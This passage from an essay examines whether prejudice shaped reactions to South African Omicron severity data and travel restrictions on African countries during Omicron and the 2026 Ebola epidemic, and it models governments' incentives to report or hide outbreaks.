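Some evidence suggests that officials held British data to the same standard. Susan Hopkins, chief medical adviser at the UK Health Security Agency, told the Health and Social Care Committee on 16 December that her agency needed about 250 patients in hospital with Omicron before it could compare the variant with Delta (*Oral evidence*, 2021). At the same hearing, Whitty said that no clinical study from South Africa, Britain or anywhere else had yet shown with confidence how well vaccines would prevent hospital admissions and deaths. He expected reasonable data to come from South Africa first. Whitty was also sceptical of bad news, not just of good news from Africa. When the committee's chair asked about a London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine forecast of 20 to 30 million British infections, he declined to endorse it and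 said he was extremely cautious about such models.

The way people treated the first British figures supports Madhi better. On the day of the hearing, Britain had reported only 15 hospital patients with confirmed Omicron, though Whitty said the real number was much higher. At about the same time, Hopkins's agency said it had too little data to assess severity fully, but that in the British data "there is no signal that supports a difference in the intrinsic virulence". Researchers at Imperial College London also found no evidence of milder disease, and warned that their hospital data were very limited. CIDRAP, an American infectious disease news service, reported that the British findings cast doubt on whether Omicron was less severe.

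The British figures should have cast very little doubt on the South African findings. By Hopkins's own standard, Britain did not yet have enough patients for a difference to show up, so failing to see one was almost no evidence that none existed. The South African findings had their own problems, but they rested on far more cases. Anyone who let the British figures cancel them out was giving South African evidence too little weight, which is what the first premise requires. It is harder to show why they did so. British readers had an obvious reason to prefer data about British patients, and the objection about earlier infections made the South African results harder to apply to Britain.

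Some foreign commentators also underrated South Africa's capabilities. A commentary published by Bangor University on 23 December said that South Africa lacked an ability similar to Britain's to sequence and track variants. Britain did sequence on a much larger scale. But South Africa had set up a national sequencing network early in the pandemic, using laboratories it had built up over decades of fighting HIV and tuberculosis, and that network had identified both Beta and Omicron. The same commentary called the country's Omicron data compelling, so if prejudice was involved, it did not prevent that conclusion.

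### What later data showed

Wolter and colleagues published the first large South African analysis in January 2022. They used the test failure to separate probable Omicron infections from others diagnosed in the same two months. Of 10,547 people with probable Omicron, 2.4% went into hospital, compared with 12.8% of 948 people with other infections. After adjustment for age, sex, province, type of health care and known earlier infection, the odds of admission were 80% lower. Among patients already in hospital, the odds of severe disease were 70% lower than for Delta patients earlier in the year, but not clearly lower than for patients with other variants at the same time. Wolter and colleagues thought earlier immunity probably explained part of the difference, and could not adjust the admission figures for vaccination.

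South African estimates also varied. *SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant*, a review article, reports a 73% fall in the probability of severe illness in Gauteng but a fall of only about 25% in the risk of severe admission or death in the Western Cape. Someone who had seen only South African evidence could reasonably have believed Omicron was milder but would have had little idea by how much.

English data did the most to distinguish Omicron's own severity from the effects of immunity in the people it infected. In *Comparative analysis of the risks of hospitalisation and death* (2022), Nyberg, Ferguson and colleagues followed 1.5 million people who tested positive between 29 November 2021 and 9 January 2022. Compared with people of similar age, region and vaccination status who had Delta, people with Omicron had a 59% lower risk of hospital admission and a 69% lower risk of death. Among the unvaccinated,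 the risk of admission was 70% lower, after adjustment for recorded past infections. The difference was larger in this group, whereas it should have been smaller if vaccines were the reason Omicron looked mild. Children under ten were an exception, with about the same risk of admission from either variant. *Severity and outcomes of Omicron variant of SARS-CoV-2 compared to Delta variant*, which pools studies from several countries, reports an overall fall in admissions of 56%.

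The South African scientists were therefore right that Omicron was milder. The people it infected were better protected, but the virus itself was also less dangerous, which the scientists' first data could not establish. British doubt did not last long either. Before the end of December, the BMJ reported, Hopkins's agency had found a lower risk of hospital admission in its own data, in line with early studies from England, Scotland and South Africa. The British studies did more than repeat the South African finding, because they tested it in an older and more heavily vaccinated population, and whether it would hold there was the main doubt. There is still some truth in the objection that the finding seemed to count only once British scientists had repeated it, much as a local researcher's work may need a foreign co-author to be taken seriously.

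So the first premise probably holds for people who treated the tiny British samples as a rebuttal, and perhaps for Johnson. It is much harder to defend in the case of Whitty, who gave reasons that South African scientists also gave. Neither his statements nor the agency's contain direct evidence for the second premise.

### Why precautions reveal so little about belief

A made-up example shows how little a government's actions reveal about what it believes. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose two officials begin with a probability of 0.7 that Omicron is as severe as Delta, and 0.3 that it is milder. They then see the same South African hospital data. The first official judges that such data are six times likelier if Omicron is milder. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that it is as severe as Delta falls to

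*0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 6) = 0.28*

The second official counts the same data as only twice as likely if Omicron is milder, and stops at

*0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 2) = 0.54*

If six is the right weight for the evidence, the gap between the first official's probability of 0.28 and the second's of 0.54 reflects a large credibility deficit. The second official still thinks Omicron is probably as bad as Delta, while the first thinks it probably isn't.

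Suppose a precaution brings a loss of 1 unit but prevents a loss of 10 if Omicron is as severe as Delta. The precaution is worth taking whenever the probability that Omicron is that severe is above 0.1. Both officials put the probability higher than that, so both take it. The data would have to be more than 21 times as likely under the milder hypothesis before either would stop. A journalist who sees only that both governments ordered more boosters cannot tell which official gave South African doctors' evidence the weight it deserved.

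Their choices would differ only over a more disruptive measure, such as a lockdown that is worth it above 0.4. England faced roughly that kind of choice after Christmas, and the government did not impose the lockdown many people had expected. By then it also had British data, so the decision does not show how much weight it had given to the South African data.

Even a person's degree of belief does not reveal the reason for it. Suppose the hospital data had a 0.9 chance of appearing if Omicron is milder and a 0.15 chance if it isn't, a ratio of six. An official who thinks that earlier infections could easily have produced the same data might raise the second figure to 0.45, lowering the ratio to two. Another official might also arrive at two by assuming that African hospitals keep bad records. Both end up with the same probability, but only the second has treated the doctors unjustly. This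 makes the severity dispute a difficult test case, because a good rival explanation was available to everyone, including anyone who was prejudiced.

### Experiments that change only the source

Experimenters can get around the difficulty by showing people identical evidence under different names, but few have done so. Skopec, Issa and colleagues screened more than 3,000 titles for *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (2020). They found only three randomised studies of geographic bias in how people judge research, and just one of these compared rich countries with poor ones.

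Matthew Harris and colleagues at Imperial College London ran that trial and published it in 2017. They asked clinicians working in England to rate four research abstracts in what was presented as a speed-reading survey. A month later the clinicians rated the same abstracts again, but the researchers had switched the supposed source between a rich country (Harvard in the United States or Freiburg in Germany) and a poor one (Addis Ababa in Ethiopia or Mzuzu in Malawi), so that each clinician's two ratings could be compared. *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries* (Smith, 2017) reports that 347 of the 551 clinicians who did the first round completed both, and only three noticed the switch. Some abstracts carried an Oxford label both times as a control, and their scores did not change.

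On scales from 0 to 100, the same abstract scored higher with a rich-country label by these amounts:

| What clinicians rated | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | 1.35 | −0.06 to 2.76 |
| Relevance to their work | 4.50 | 3.16 to 5.83 |
| Likelihood of recommending it to a colleague | 3.05 | 1.77 to 4.33 |

Smith, a former editor of The BMJ, describes the gap in relevance and recommendation as around 25%, which is misleading because the average differences are much smaller. Reuters Health's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations* shows that this figure was the largest single difference, for the relevance of a trial of a cholesterol drug.

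The pattern of the differences matters more than their size. The clinicians showed no clear bias about the strength of the evidence, which is the judgement closest to believing or disbelieving a speaker. Harris and colleagues suggest that doctors have well-known criteria for judging strength, which leave less room for bias. The clear differences were in relevance and recommendation, and relevance depends partly on place, since an English doctor might reasonably wonder whether a result from Malawi applies to patients in Leeds. Walter Kukull, an American epidemiologist, told Reuters Health that reviewers may also be judging whether researchers had the resources and expertise to do the work, and called this "a purposeful judgment". That defence is only partly convincing, because although it is reasonable to ask about resources, a low rating based on a country's name alone can hide a prejudice.

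A later experiment involved 233 people who work in or with French-speaking African countries, mainly as project managers, researchers or health professionals. In *When the messenger is more important than the message* (2022), Fillol, McSween-Cadieux and colleagues gave each of them one of seven versions of a policy brief about containing infectious disease outbreaks. The text was the same in every version, but six carried the name of a donor, university or international organisation, either African or from Europe or North America, and the seventh named no author.

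Fillol and colleagues expected readers to prefer the European and North American sources, but found no significant overall effect of location. In separate analyses of each type of organisation, readers rated the brief 0.886 points lower on a five-point quality scale when it came from the African university rather than the European or North American one, and rated their likelihood of using it 0.670 points lower. But they rated its quality 0.510 points higher when it came from the African donor rather than the European or North American one.

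The university result is striking but uncertain, because it compares groups of fewer than 40 people and the researchers decided when to stop collecting data after looking at preliminary results, which makes chance findings more likely. The version with no author scored 3.66 for quality on average, almost the same as the African university's 3.63, while the foreign university scored 4.20. Readers may have given extra credit to the foreign name and not taken any away from the African one. Fricker's main concern is with people who get too little credibility, but when people compete for attention, giving one of them unearned credibility can have much the same effect on the others. Many of the participants were African, so this is not simply a case of rich countries looking down on poor ones.

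The largest experiment found little evidence of bias by country or institution. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* (2021), Nielsen, Baker and colleagues asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract from a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American university or a less prestigious foreign one. They published their analysis plan in advance. Across the fields, country or institution changed the score by at most about a quarter of a point on a 16-point range. Public health researchers were less inclined to open the full article when the university was outside the United States, but this was one of only two significant results in 36 comparisons, and the other favoured the less prestigious university. The experiment was not mainly about poor countries, and it could not detect scientists who skip foreign work without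 reading it.

Research on attitudes gave less reassuring results than the ratings did. Two members of Harris's team tested how quickly 321 health professionals and researchers paired words such as "credible" or "worthless" with rich and poor countries. Smith reports that four-fifths associated good research with rich countries to some degree. When asked directly, 58% disagreed that poor countries were as likely as rich ones to produce good research, though some of them may have been thinking of money and laboratories. Participants' answers to the direct question did not correlate with their results on the speed test.

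These experiments make it plausible that prejudice influenced some reactions to South Africa's evidence, but they are weak evidence that it was the main cause. The poor-country labels in Harris's trial came from Ethiopia and Malawi, which are much poorer than South Africa and less known for virology. The participants rated finished research at leisure, whereas officials in December 2021 had a few weeks of incomplete hospital records and an epidemic that was doubling every two days. Prejudice might matter more under that pressure, because people rely on shortcuts, or less, because so many experts are checking the same numbers. A closer test would be to give health officials the early Pretoria figures, tell half of them that the data came from Pretoria and the rest that it came from Copenhagen, and ask them all how likely it was that Omicron was milder.

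## Prejudice and the unequal use of travel restrictions

Researchers can look for prejudice in travel restrictions by comparing how governments treated countries that posed about the same danger. They can't isolate the effect of a country's identity as cleanly as an experimenter who changes only the name on a research abstract. If African countries face more frequent, broader or longer restrictions than equally risky countries elsewhere, prejudice is one possible reason. This prejudice need not involve disbelief, since a government can accept everything a country reports and still see its people as more dangerous than other travellers.

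### Comparing countries that pose the same risk

The danger from a country's travellers depends on how many come and what share of them carry the disease:

*expected infected arrivals = travellers × share infected*

Suppose 200 people a week arrive from one country, where 1 traveller in 100 is infected, and 40,000 from another, where 1 in 10,000 is. On average, two infected people would arrive each week from the first country and four from the second. Banning travel from the second would stop more infections but disrupt 200 times as many journeys, so a government without prejudice might ban only the first. A fair comparison therefore needs countries where a similar share of travellers is infected.

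That share is rarely known, and official case counts are a poor guide to it where testing is weak. If a country sequences *n* randomly chosen samples and doesn't find a variant, we can be 95% confident that the variant's share of infections is below roughly 3/*n*. With 30 samples, the share could still be as high as about 10%; with 3,000, the limit falls to about 0.1%. "No cases detected" is therefore weak evidence that a variant is absent from a country that sequences few samples. Local spread also matters, because a chain of local infections may include people nobody has found, whereas a patient who caught the disease abroad and went straight into isolation is little evidence that the next passenger from that country is infected.

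Even if African countries still fared worse after all these adjustments, there could be explanations other than prejudice. A government loses little by banning flights from a small trading partner, which has few ways to retaliate. Choosing countries for these reasons may be unfair, but it is not a judgement about Africans. Prejudice becomes a more likely explanation when a government's stated criteria do not explain which countries it restricts.

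### Southern Africa and Europe in late 2021

In November 2021 Britain and the United States banned travel from a group of southern African countries, most of which had not detected Omicron when the bans began. Within days Belgium, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and Portugal reported cases. Dutch scientists found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa announced the variant. Yet neither the British nor the American list ever included a country outside Africa. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called such restrictions "travel apartheid".

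Risk could explain most of this in the last days of November. Many of the first European cases had links to southern Africa, and the American argument about undetected spread among South Africa's neighbours was reasonable. Britain added Nigeria after health officials linked a growing number of English cases to travel there. Both governments left out Egypt, although Belgium's first known patient had been there, so they were not simply banning travel from all of Africa.

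The risk explanation had become much weaker by mid-December 2021. Omicron was overtaking Delta in London, and a passenger from Heathrow may well have been more likely to carry it than one from Malawi, though nobody measured this. The United States tightened its testing rules for all air travellers but did not bar people coming from Britain. It kept its ban on travel from southern Africa, including Malawi, until the end of the month. Of the comparisons available from 2021, this is the hardest to explain by risk. It is easier to explain by the disruption a ban would cause, since far more people travel and do business between the United States and Britain.

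France made a different choice. From 18 December it barred most travellers from Britain for about four weeks because Omicron was spreading there.

### The bans on Britain over Alpha

Britain had already suffered a reporting penalty, the loss caused by others' reactions to a truthful report of a danger. In December 2020 its scientists found that a new variant, later named Alpha, was spreading quickly in south-east England. Within days more than 40 countries barred arrivals from Britain, by the BBC's count. France stopped even accompanied freight for 48 hours, which left thousands of lorry drivers stuck in Kent. Germany and Switzerland imposed the same restrictions on Britain and South Africa because of Alpha and Beta. Sweden also barred travellers from Denmark, which had found Alpha through unusually extensive sequencing.

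These bans are strong evidence against the idea that governments punish only poor or African countries for finding variants. They did not obviously involve fewer countries than the Omicron bans, because the WHO's early count of 56 for Omicron covered travel measures of every kind, some milder than a ban. The United States had also barred most visitors from Britain and much of the European Union from March 2020 until 8 November 2021, less than three weeks before it acted against southern Africa.

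The Alpha bans are weaker evidence about the breadth and duration of restrictions. Most covered only Britain and not Ireland, although people move freely across the land border between the two. France reopened quickly to lorry drivers and some other travellers with a negative test, because both countries needed the freight. Lesotho was on the Omicron lists because of its neighbour, South Africa, and had much less to bargain with than Britain.

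### The Ebola epidemic of 2026

The Bundibugyo virus is a rare member of the Ebola family, with no licensed vaccine or specific treatment. It spreads through contact with infected body fluids, and only after symptoms begin, which can be up to 21 days after infection. It is therefore much less likely than Omicron to spread through an airport, but an infected passenger who has no symptoms yet can pass a temperature check and fall ill at home.

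The first suspected patient in the 2026 epidemic was a health worker in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) who developed symptoms on 24 April, according to AJMC's *Uganda Closes Its High Traffic Border* (2026). Uganda declared an outbreak on 15 May after cases arrived from the DRC. On 17 May the WHO's Director-General declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). This was the first time a Director-General had done so before convening the Emergency Committee, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026).

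The next day, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred entry to foreign nationals who had been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. On 22 May, the CDC's *Order Suspending the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* extended the bar to US permanent residents. Canada suspended immigration documents for 90 days for residents of the same three countries and linked the measure to the football World Cup. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also imposed travel restrictions on all three.

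The American ban was only partly "nationality-based", as Völkerrechtsblog calls it. The order applied to people who had been in the three countries "regardless of their country of origin", so it kept out a German who had just visited Kampala but not a Congolese citizen who had spent the past month in Brussels. Nationality mattered because the order exempted Americans, who can carry the virus as easily as anyone else. That exemption later shrank. In July the government said it might keep Americans leaving the DRC off flights home until 21 days had passed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. renews Ebola travel rules for citizens leaving DR Congo* (2026). From 3 November until 18 December, everyone flying to the United States, citizens included, must sign a statement that they have not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days, according to James's *New Ebola travel rule kicks in for all passengers heading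 to US* (2026). The government also seems to want the power to restrict entry for longer, since it has extended until May 2027 the rule that lets entry bans cover permanent residents, as Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) reported.

Rich Western governments did not all support travel bans. When the United States urged Europe to impose Ebola travel bans before the World Cup, the European Union replied that there was no evidence it needed extra border measures, according to Africanews' *US urges Europe to impose Ebola travel bans* (2026).

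The case for restrictions is strongest for the DRC itself. By 2 December it had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths, and the virus was still spreading in 44 health zones, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Health workers were following up only 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, against a target of 95%. No country outside Africa had a comparable epidemic, so singling out the DRC is not in itself a sign of prejudice. The WHO still advises against general bans. According to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026), the WHO's recommendations of 25 November ask other countries for targeted measures to find and assess travellers who may have been exposed, without unnecessary interference with flights.

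Whether the American ban needed to cover the whole DRC is open to question, though. Two eastern provinces, Ituri and Nord Kivu, account for over 90% of recent cases, and American rules allow the CDC to restrict a region rather than an entire country. The agency distinguished between provinces when it advised Americans about travelling to the DRC, with its sternest warning for three in the east, but when restricting arrivals it treated a country the size of western Europe as one place. A practical defence is that a passport stamp shows that someone has been in the DRC but not which province they visited.

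South Sudan had no confirmed Ebola cases. CDC's *Continuing the Suspension of the Right to Introduce Certain Persons* (2026), the order of 13 July, acknowledges this and gives three reasons for including the country: its nearness to affected areas, its limited health care and the movement of people across its borders. The United States made the same argument about South Africa's neighbours in 2021. Ebola kills so many patients that, unlike Omicron, it is unlikely to spread unnoticed for months, but an outbreak can go undetected for weeks where clinics are few. The order did not cover Rwanda, which borders Nord Kivu, so the CDC was not treating every nearby African country alike.

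### France's single case and Kenya's cluster

In June 2026 France found an imported Ebola case in a health worker who had spent a month helping with the response in the DRC. The patient left the DRC without symptoms, met every travel requirement then in force, and sought care in France after becoming mildly ill, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges sustained vigilance, solidarity following imported Ebola case in France* (2026). No government appears to have restricted travel from France. The American order of July cites the French patient as proof that infected people can cross continents before falling ill, but uses this to justify keeping restrictions on the three African countries.

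Kenya confirmed its first imported case on 6 October, in a traveller who had come from the DRC through Uganda. On 30 October Saudi Arabia stopped issuing visas to people arriving from Kenya, barred anyone who had stayed there in the previous 21 days, and told its citizens not to travel there, Riyadh Daily reported. Kuwait, Madagascar and El Salvador also imposed restrictions. Radio France Internationale reported that Saudi Arabia sent back more than 300 Kenyans with valid work permits (allAfrica, *Ebola*, 2026). Aden Duale, Kenya's health minister, said the country had traced every contact of its first patient and deserved congratulations.

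The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, directly alleged unequal treatment. In its statement, published by allAfrica as *Africa CDC Stands With Kenya* (2026), the agency pointed to the French case and asked governments to apply the same scientific standards wherever an imported case appears. It said African countries must not face disproportionate restrictions "simply because they are African".

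The two situations differed in ways that matter:

| | France, June | Kenya, October |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases | 1 | 9, of whom 2 died |
| Spread inside the country | None reported | 8 cases linked to the first patient |
| How the first patient was exposed | Worked in the Ebola response in the DRC | Travelled from the DRC through Uganda |
| Restrictions by other countries | None reported | At least four countries |

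A government could reasonably worry more about Kenya, because people there had caught the virus locally. The timing of the Saudi ban also made some sense at first, because Kenya's last new case was on 19 October and anyone that patient had infected might not have fallen ill until about 9 November. That reason no longer applied by 17 November, when Kenya had still found no new cases and had begun the 42-day countdown to declaring its outbreak over (WHO, 2026). A ban on everybody who had been in Kenya was also very broad for nine linked cases in a country of more than 50 million people, especially since the authorities said they had found all the contacts.

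Nigeria is a closer match for France. It reported its first case on 20 October, in a traveller who had apparently been in eastern DRC on business. Cameroon, Benin and Madagascar responded by tightening health checks (Diarra, 2026, *Ebola Alert Spreads Beyond Nigeria*). The Saudi announcement ten days later named Kenya but not Nigeria, although it also barred people who had been in any country with an active Ebola outbreak, which could include Nigeria. Naming only Kenya makes sense if Saudi officials were reacting mainly to local spread, but is odd if they were reacting to Africa as such.

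### Restrictions on Uganda after its outbreak ended

The restrictions on Uganda lasted well beyond its outbreak. Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, with no new ones after 21 June. All 836 known contacts had completed monitoring by late July, when Africa CDC asked the United States to remove Uganda from its list, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC urges U.S. to remove Ebola-related entry restriction on Uganda* (2026). Accounts differ on whether Uganda declared the outbreak over on 28 July or in August.

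The United States nevertheless renewed its restrictions in August, September and October. The CDC's page on them, *Order* (2026), still named Uganda in October. Canada extended its measures on 28 September. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures* (2026) cited an "evolving risk" in Uganda and South Sudan. The World Cup had ended two months earlier, so it cannot have been the only reason. Qatar did not lift its restrictions until late November, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Welcomes Qatar's Decision to Lift Ebola-Related Travel and Visa Restrictions* (2026).

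The CDC's own criteria help to judge this. They include the number of cases, any rapid increase, sustained local spread, the quality of contact tracing and the strength of the health system. From August, Uganda resembled France much more than the DRC on most of them. The exception was geography, as the July order warned that people kept crossing into Uganda overland from the DRC, some of them to seek medical care. The October cases showed that this concern was justified. The Kenyan and Nigerian patients had both passed through Uganda's Entebbe airport on 3 October, according to a Premium Times article, allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026). But a government worried about travellers from the DRC can ask passengers whether they have been there instead of barring everyone who has been in Uganda. The United States began asking passengers this in November.

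The United Arab Emirates went further. Xinhua's *UAE eases Ebola-related travel restrictions on Ugandans* (2026) reported that in November the country began to admit Ugandan nationals who had been outside Uganda for at least 21 days. This implies that it had been turning away Ugandans who had been abroad for longer than the virus takes to cause symptoms. A Ugandan who had spent the whole summer in London posed no more risk of Ebola than a British neighbour, so caution cannot justify a rule that separates them by nationality. Officials may have adopted the rule out of prejudice, or because a passport is easier to check than a travel history.

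Uganda's problem does not seem to have been that other countries disbelieved it. A senior Ugandan health official asked them to "trust Uganda's proven expertise", but the United States, in its July order, repeated Uganda's case numbers without questioning them and credited the country with significant experience of Ebola. If Uganda suffered an injustice, it was mostly a broken bargain rather than a credibility deficit.

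### African governments' own restrictions

Uganda closed its border with the DRC on 27 May, when it had seven confirmed cases and the DRC had 121. According to AJMC, a WHO spokesperson said the closure was "implemented out of fear" and had "no basis in science", because people would cross at unofficial points where nobody checks for the virus. In June Uganda complained that other countries' bans on its own travellers were unfair, according to The Standard's *Uganda slams 'unfair' Ebola air travel restrictions*. In October, just after the Nigerian patient had passed through Uganda, it barred anyone who had been in the DRC from changing planes there. At the time, Uganda was insisting that the patient's transit did not show she had caught the virus in Uganda.

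In June, Mauritius barred foreigners who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan, but set separate rules for its citizens and for foreigners with residence, work or study permits, according to allAfrica's *Maurice renforce ses mesures sanitaires face au risque Ebola sur le continent* (2026). South Sudan had no more confirmed cases than Mauritius. Madagascar restricted travel from Kenya.

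These decisions show that governments can impose blanket restrictions on African countries without racial contempt for Africans, which makes the American and Saudi measures weaker evidence of such contempt. But the United States and Saudi Arabia may still have acted out of contempt. Uganda shares a long border with Ituri, where the epidemic was worst, so it had far more to fear than a distant country did. African officials can also be prejudiced. A Ugandan official may hold stereotypes about Congolese people, and a Mauritian official may hold them about the mainland.

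### Why governments close their borders

*Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (Worsnop, 2017) traces the trade and travel barriers that governments imposed during the 2009 influenza pandemic to politics at home. In Worsnop's account, leaders want voters to see that the government is protecting them, and closing a border is attractive where a weak health system offers few better ways to do so. This explanation fits some of the smaller countries that imposed restrictions on Kenya, but not the United States, which has specialised units for treating Ebola patients.

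*Pandemic Response as Border Politics*, by Michael Kenwick and Beth Simmons (2020), fits the American case better. Kenwick and Simmons call a state's existing commitment to displaying and enforcing control of its borders, through walls, fences and checkpoints for example, its "border orientation". They found that border orientation and public opinion helped to explain governments' use of border controls against COVID-19, and that no clear scientific consensus supported the controls. They argue that governments find it convenient to blame a virus on the outside world because domestic measures burden voters more. A government with a strong border orientation would readily close its borders whichever country reported an outbreak.

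Both studies explain which governments impose restrictions. Prejudice is a claim about which countries they impose them on, and to test it, researchers would need data on pairs of countries. For every possible restricting country *i* and restricted country *j*, they could estimate

*tendency to restrict = a(i) + b × risk(i, j) + c × cost(i, j) + d × African(j)*

where *a(i)* captures how readily country *i* closes its borders to anybody, *risk* covers infections, local spread, testing and travel between the two, and *cost* is what the restricting country would lose in trade and tourism. *African* is 1 for an African country and 0 otherwise. If *d* were clearly above zero across many outbreaks, African countries would be facing restrictions that neither risk nor cost explains. Ebola outbreaks alone could not supply the answer, because they nearly always begin in Africa and leave too few comparable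 countries elsewhere. The coronavirus variants are more useful, since they emerged in Britain, South Africa, Brazil and India within about a year.

Border anxiety and prejudice are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. Public opinion is one of the causes Kenwick and Simmons identify, and voters may be more afraid of a disease when they associate it with Africans. A minister who does not share this fear may still impose the ban those voters want. Adjusting for politics would then also remove part of the effect of prejudice.

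Fear and domestic politics mostly explain why governments restrict travel at all, as Uganda's closed border and the bans on Britain show. They explain less well why some African countries stay on a list after the original reason has gone. The American ban on Malawi in late December 2021 and the restrictions on Uganda after its outbreak are the best evidence of unequal treatment, and prejudice probably contributed to some such decisions. But governments also risked little by offending either country, and none had to explain to its own voters why the restrictions remained.

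## Silencing and whether penalties make countries withhold warnings

Critics of travel bans often warn that bans will silence whichever country finds the next dangerous outbreak. This warning conflates two claims. The first is about incentives, that a government that expects a ban may report late or not at all. The second is about injustice, that people keep what they know to themselves because their audience would not hear it properly. Either claim can be true without the other. A minister might hide an outbreak to protect tourism even though every foreign government would have believed the report, and a doctor might keep quiet because she expects foreigners to twist her words, even if her country would lose no trade.

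### What testimonial smothering requires

The philosopher Kristie Dotson described the injustice in 2011 and called it testimonial smothering. A speaker smothers her testimony when she holds it back because she expects the audience to receive it badly. Nobody orders her to be silent. She cuts her account down to what she thinks her listeners can handle. Dotson gives three conditions:

1. The testimony is risky, because harm to the speaker or her group could follow from it.
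2. The audience has shown her that it is not competent to receive it. Competent listeners can follow what she says, grasp what she means by it, and notice when they have misunderstood.
3. The incompetence comes, or seems to come, from pernicious ignorance, which is a predictable gap in people's knowledge that harms others.

In one of Dotson's examples, some black women in the United States stay silent about domestic violence because they expect outsiders to take it as proof that black men are violent. *Testimonial smothering and domestic violence disclosure in clinical contexts* applies the idea to patients who do not tell their doctors about abuse.

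A minister who fears a travel ban easily meets Dotson's condition that speaking is risky, but usually not her condition that the audience lacks the competence to understand. Foreign governments understood what South African scientists found in November 2021 and closed their borders because they believed it. A more convincing report can even bring a faster ban. A minister who hides an outbreak to avoid a ban has been deterred, but he has not smothered his testimony in Dotson's sense, because he fears being understood. The ban itself may still break the bargain in the International Health Regulations (IHR).

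Looser definitions would cover more cases. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi, 2026) describes smothering as self-censorship by a speaker who fears hostile conditions, and a travel ban is hostile. *Silencing, Epistemic Injustice, and Epistemic Paternalism* (Joly Chock and Matheson) requires only that the speaker see a reasonable risk of the audience misunderstanding or misapplying the testimony. Saudi Arabia arguably misapplied Kenya's report when it responded to nine linked Ebola cases by banning everyone who had been in Kenya. But if fear of a hostile reaction were enough, a company that hid a faulty product to avoid a boycott would also be a victim. Dotson's condition about ignorance rules that out, but it also rules out many travel bans, since a government that closes its border to please voters may know how little the ban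 will achieve.

Smothering in the strict sense could still happen in health security. For example, an official might report an outbreak promptly but leave out that it began at a market selling wild animals, because foreign audiences have repeatedly treated such details as evidence that Africans are backward. That omission would meet all three conditions. No clear example has come to light from Omicron or the 2026 Ebola epidemic, but smothering is hard to document because it leaves no statement that anyone disbelieved. To find cases, researchers would have to ask officials and scientists what they left out and why.

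They would also have to ask who did the silencing. Think Global Health's *Pandemic prevention begins home* notes that political, economic and social considerations can stop information at any point between a local clinic and the national government. If a ministry orders a doctor to say nothing because it fears a foreign ban, the doctor's own government has silenced her.

### The choice between reporting and hiding

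The losses after a country reports an outbreak can be larger than the damage from the disease. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its South American neighbours immediately banned its food. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Laxminarayan and Malani, 2006) reports that Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health care and lost work.

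Other countries want early warnings, so they would like to promise not to overreact. But once a government has been warned, it may gain from breaking that promise. Worsnop (2017), in *Provoking Barriers*, argues that countries have a reason to conceal outbreaks because nobody can make the promise credibly. Governments also do not control all of the losses. *Travel restrictions and infectious disease outbreaks* finds that the travel industry's own decisions did much to interrupt travel during the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Some of the loss would therefore remain even if every state obeyed Article 43.

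A simple formula shows how these pressures combine. Suppose a government has found an outbreak. If it reports, it receives aid *A* but loses *L* through other countries' reactions. If it hides the outbreak, others discover it anyway with probability *d*. The government then suffers the same losses plus an extra cost *R* for having hidden it, such as lost trust. The two choices are worth

*reporting = A − L*

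*hiding = −d × (L + R)*

Take made-up values of 20 for *A*, 60 for *L*, 0.5 for *d* and 20 for *R*. Reporting is then worth 20 − 60 = −40, and hiding is worth −0.5 × 80 = −40. The government has no material reason to prefer either, so a small change can tip the choice:

| Change | Reporting | Hiding |
|---|---|---|
| None | −40 | −40 |
| Countries that report receive 10 units of compensation | −30 | −40 |
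| The chance of discovery rises to 0.7 | −40 | −56 |
| Losses from bans fall by 10 units | −30 | −35 |

Compensation encourages reporting more than an equal cut in losses from bans. Milder bans also help a country that hides an outbreak and gets caught, which in this example cancels half of the added incentive to report. Compensation paid only to countries that report keeps its full effect.

The same losses discourage governments from looking for outbreaks. A country that never finds its outbreak cannot hide it, so it avoids the extra loss *R*. If others are as likely to discover an outbreak the country missed as one it hid, not knowing is worth −0.5 × 60 = −30, which is better than either reporting or hiding at −40. Even a government that would report honestly may then prefer weak laboratories. The formula leaves out the harm that an undetected outbreak does at home, which can reverse the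 result. Looking is worthwhile if early detection saves the country more than 10 units plus the cost of surveillance. The 10 units of compensation in the table would remove the reason not to look.

Laxminarayan and Malani's fuller model includes the harm an outbreak does at home. A government first decides how much to spend on surveillance, then whether to report any outbreak it finds. Reporting brings aid, which makes a local outbreak less likely to become a national epidemic, but it also brings losses from sanctions. The government reports when the expected benefit of the aid is at least as large as those losses. Whatever makes reporting more attractive also makes surveillance more attractive. Subsidies for surveillance are less effective than one might hope, because a government can respond by spending less of its own money. If a subsidy also gives the World Health Organization (WHO) access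 to the results, a government that does not want to report may do even less surveillance.

Laxminarayan and Malani also argue, less intuitively, that sanctions based on suspicion can encourage reporting, since a country already under restrictions has less to lose by confirming an outbreak. South Sudan, which the United States put under restrictions in 2026 without a confirmed case, was in roughly that position. But they also propose letting low-risk countries clear themselves of suspicion by having the WHO audit their surveillance and vouch for their negative tests. Uganda remained under American restrictions for months after its last case, so other governments had little reason to think that a clean record would help.

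### China and SARS

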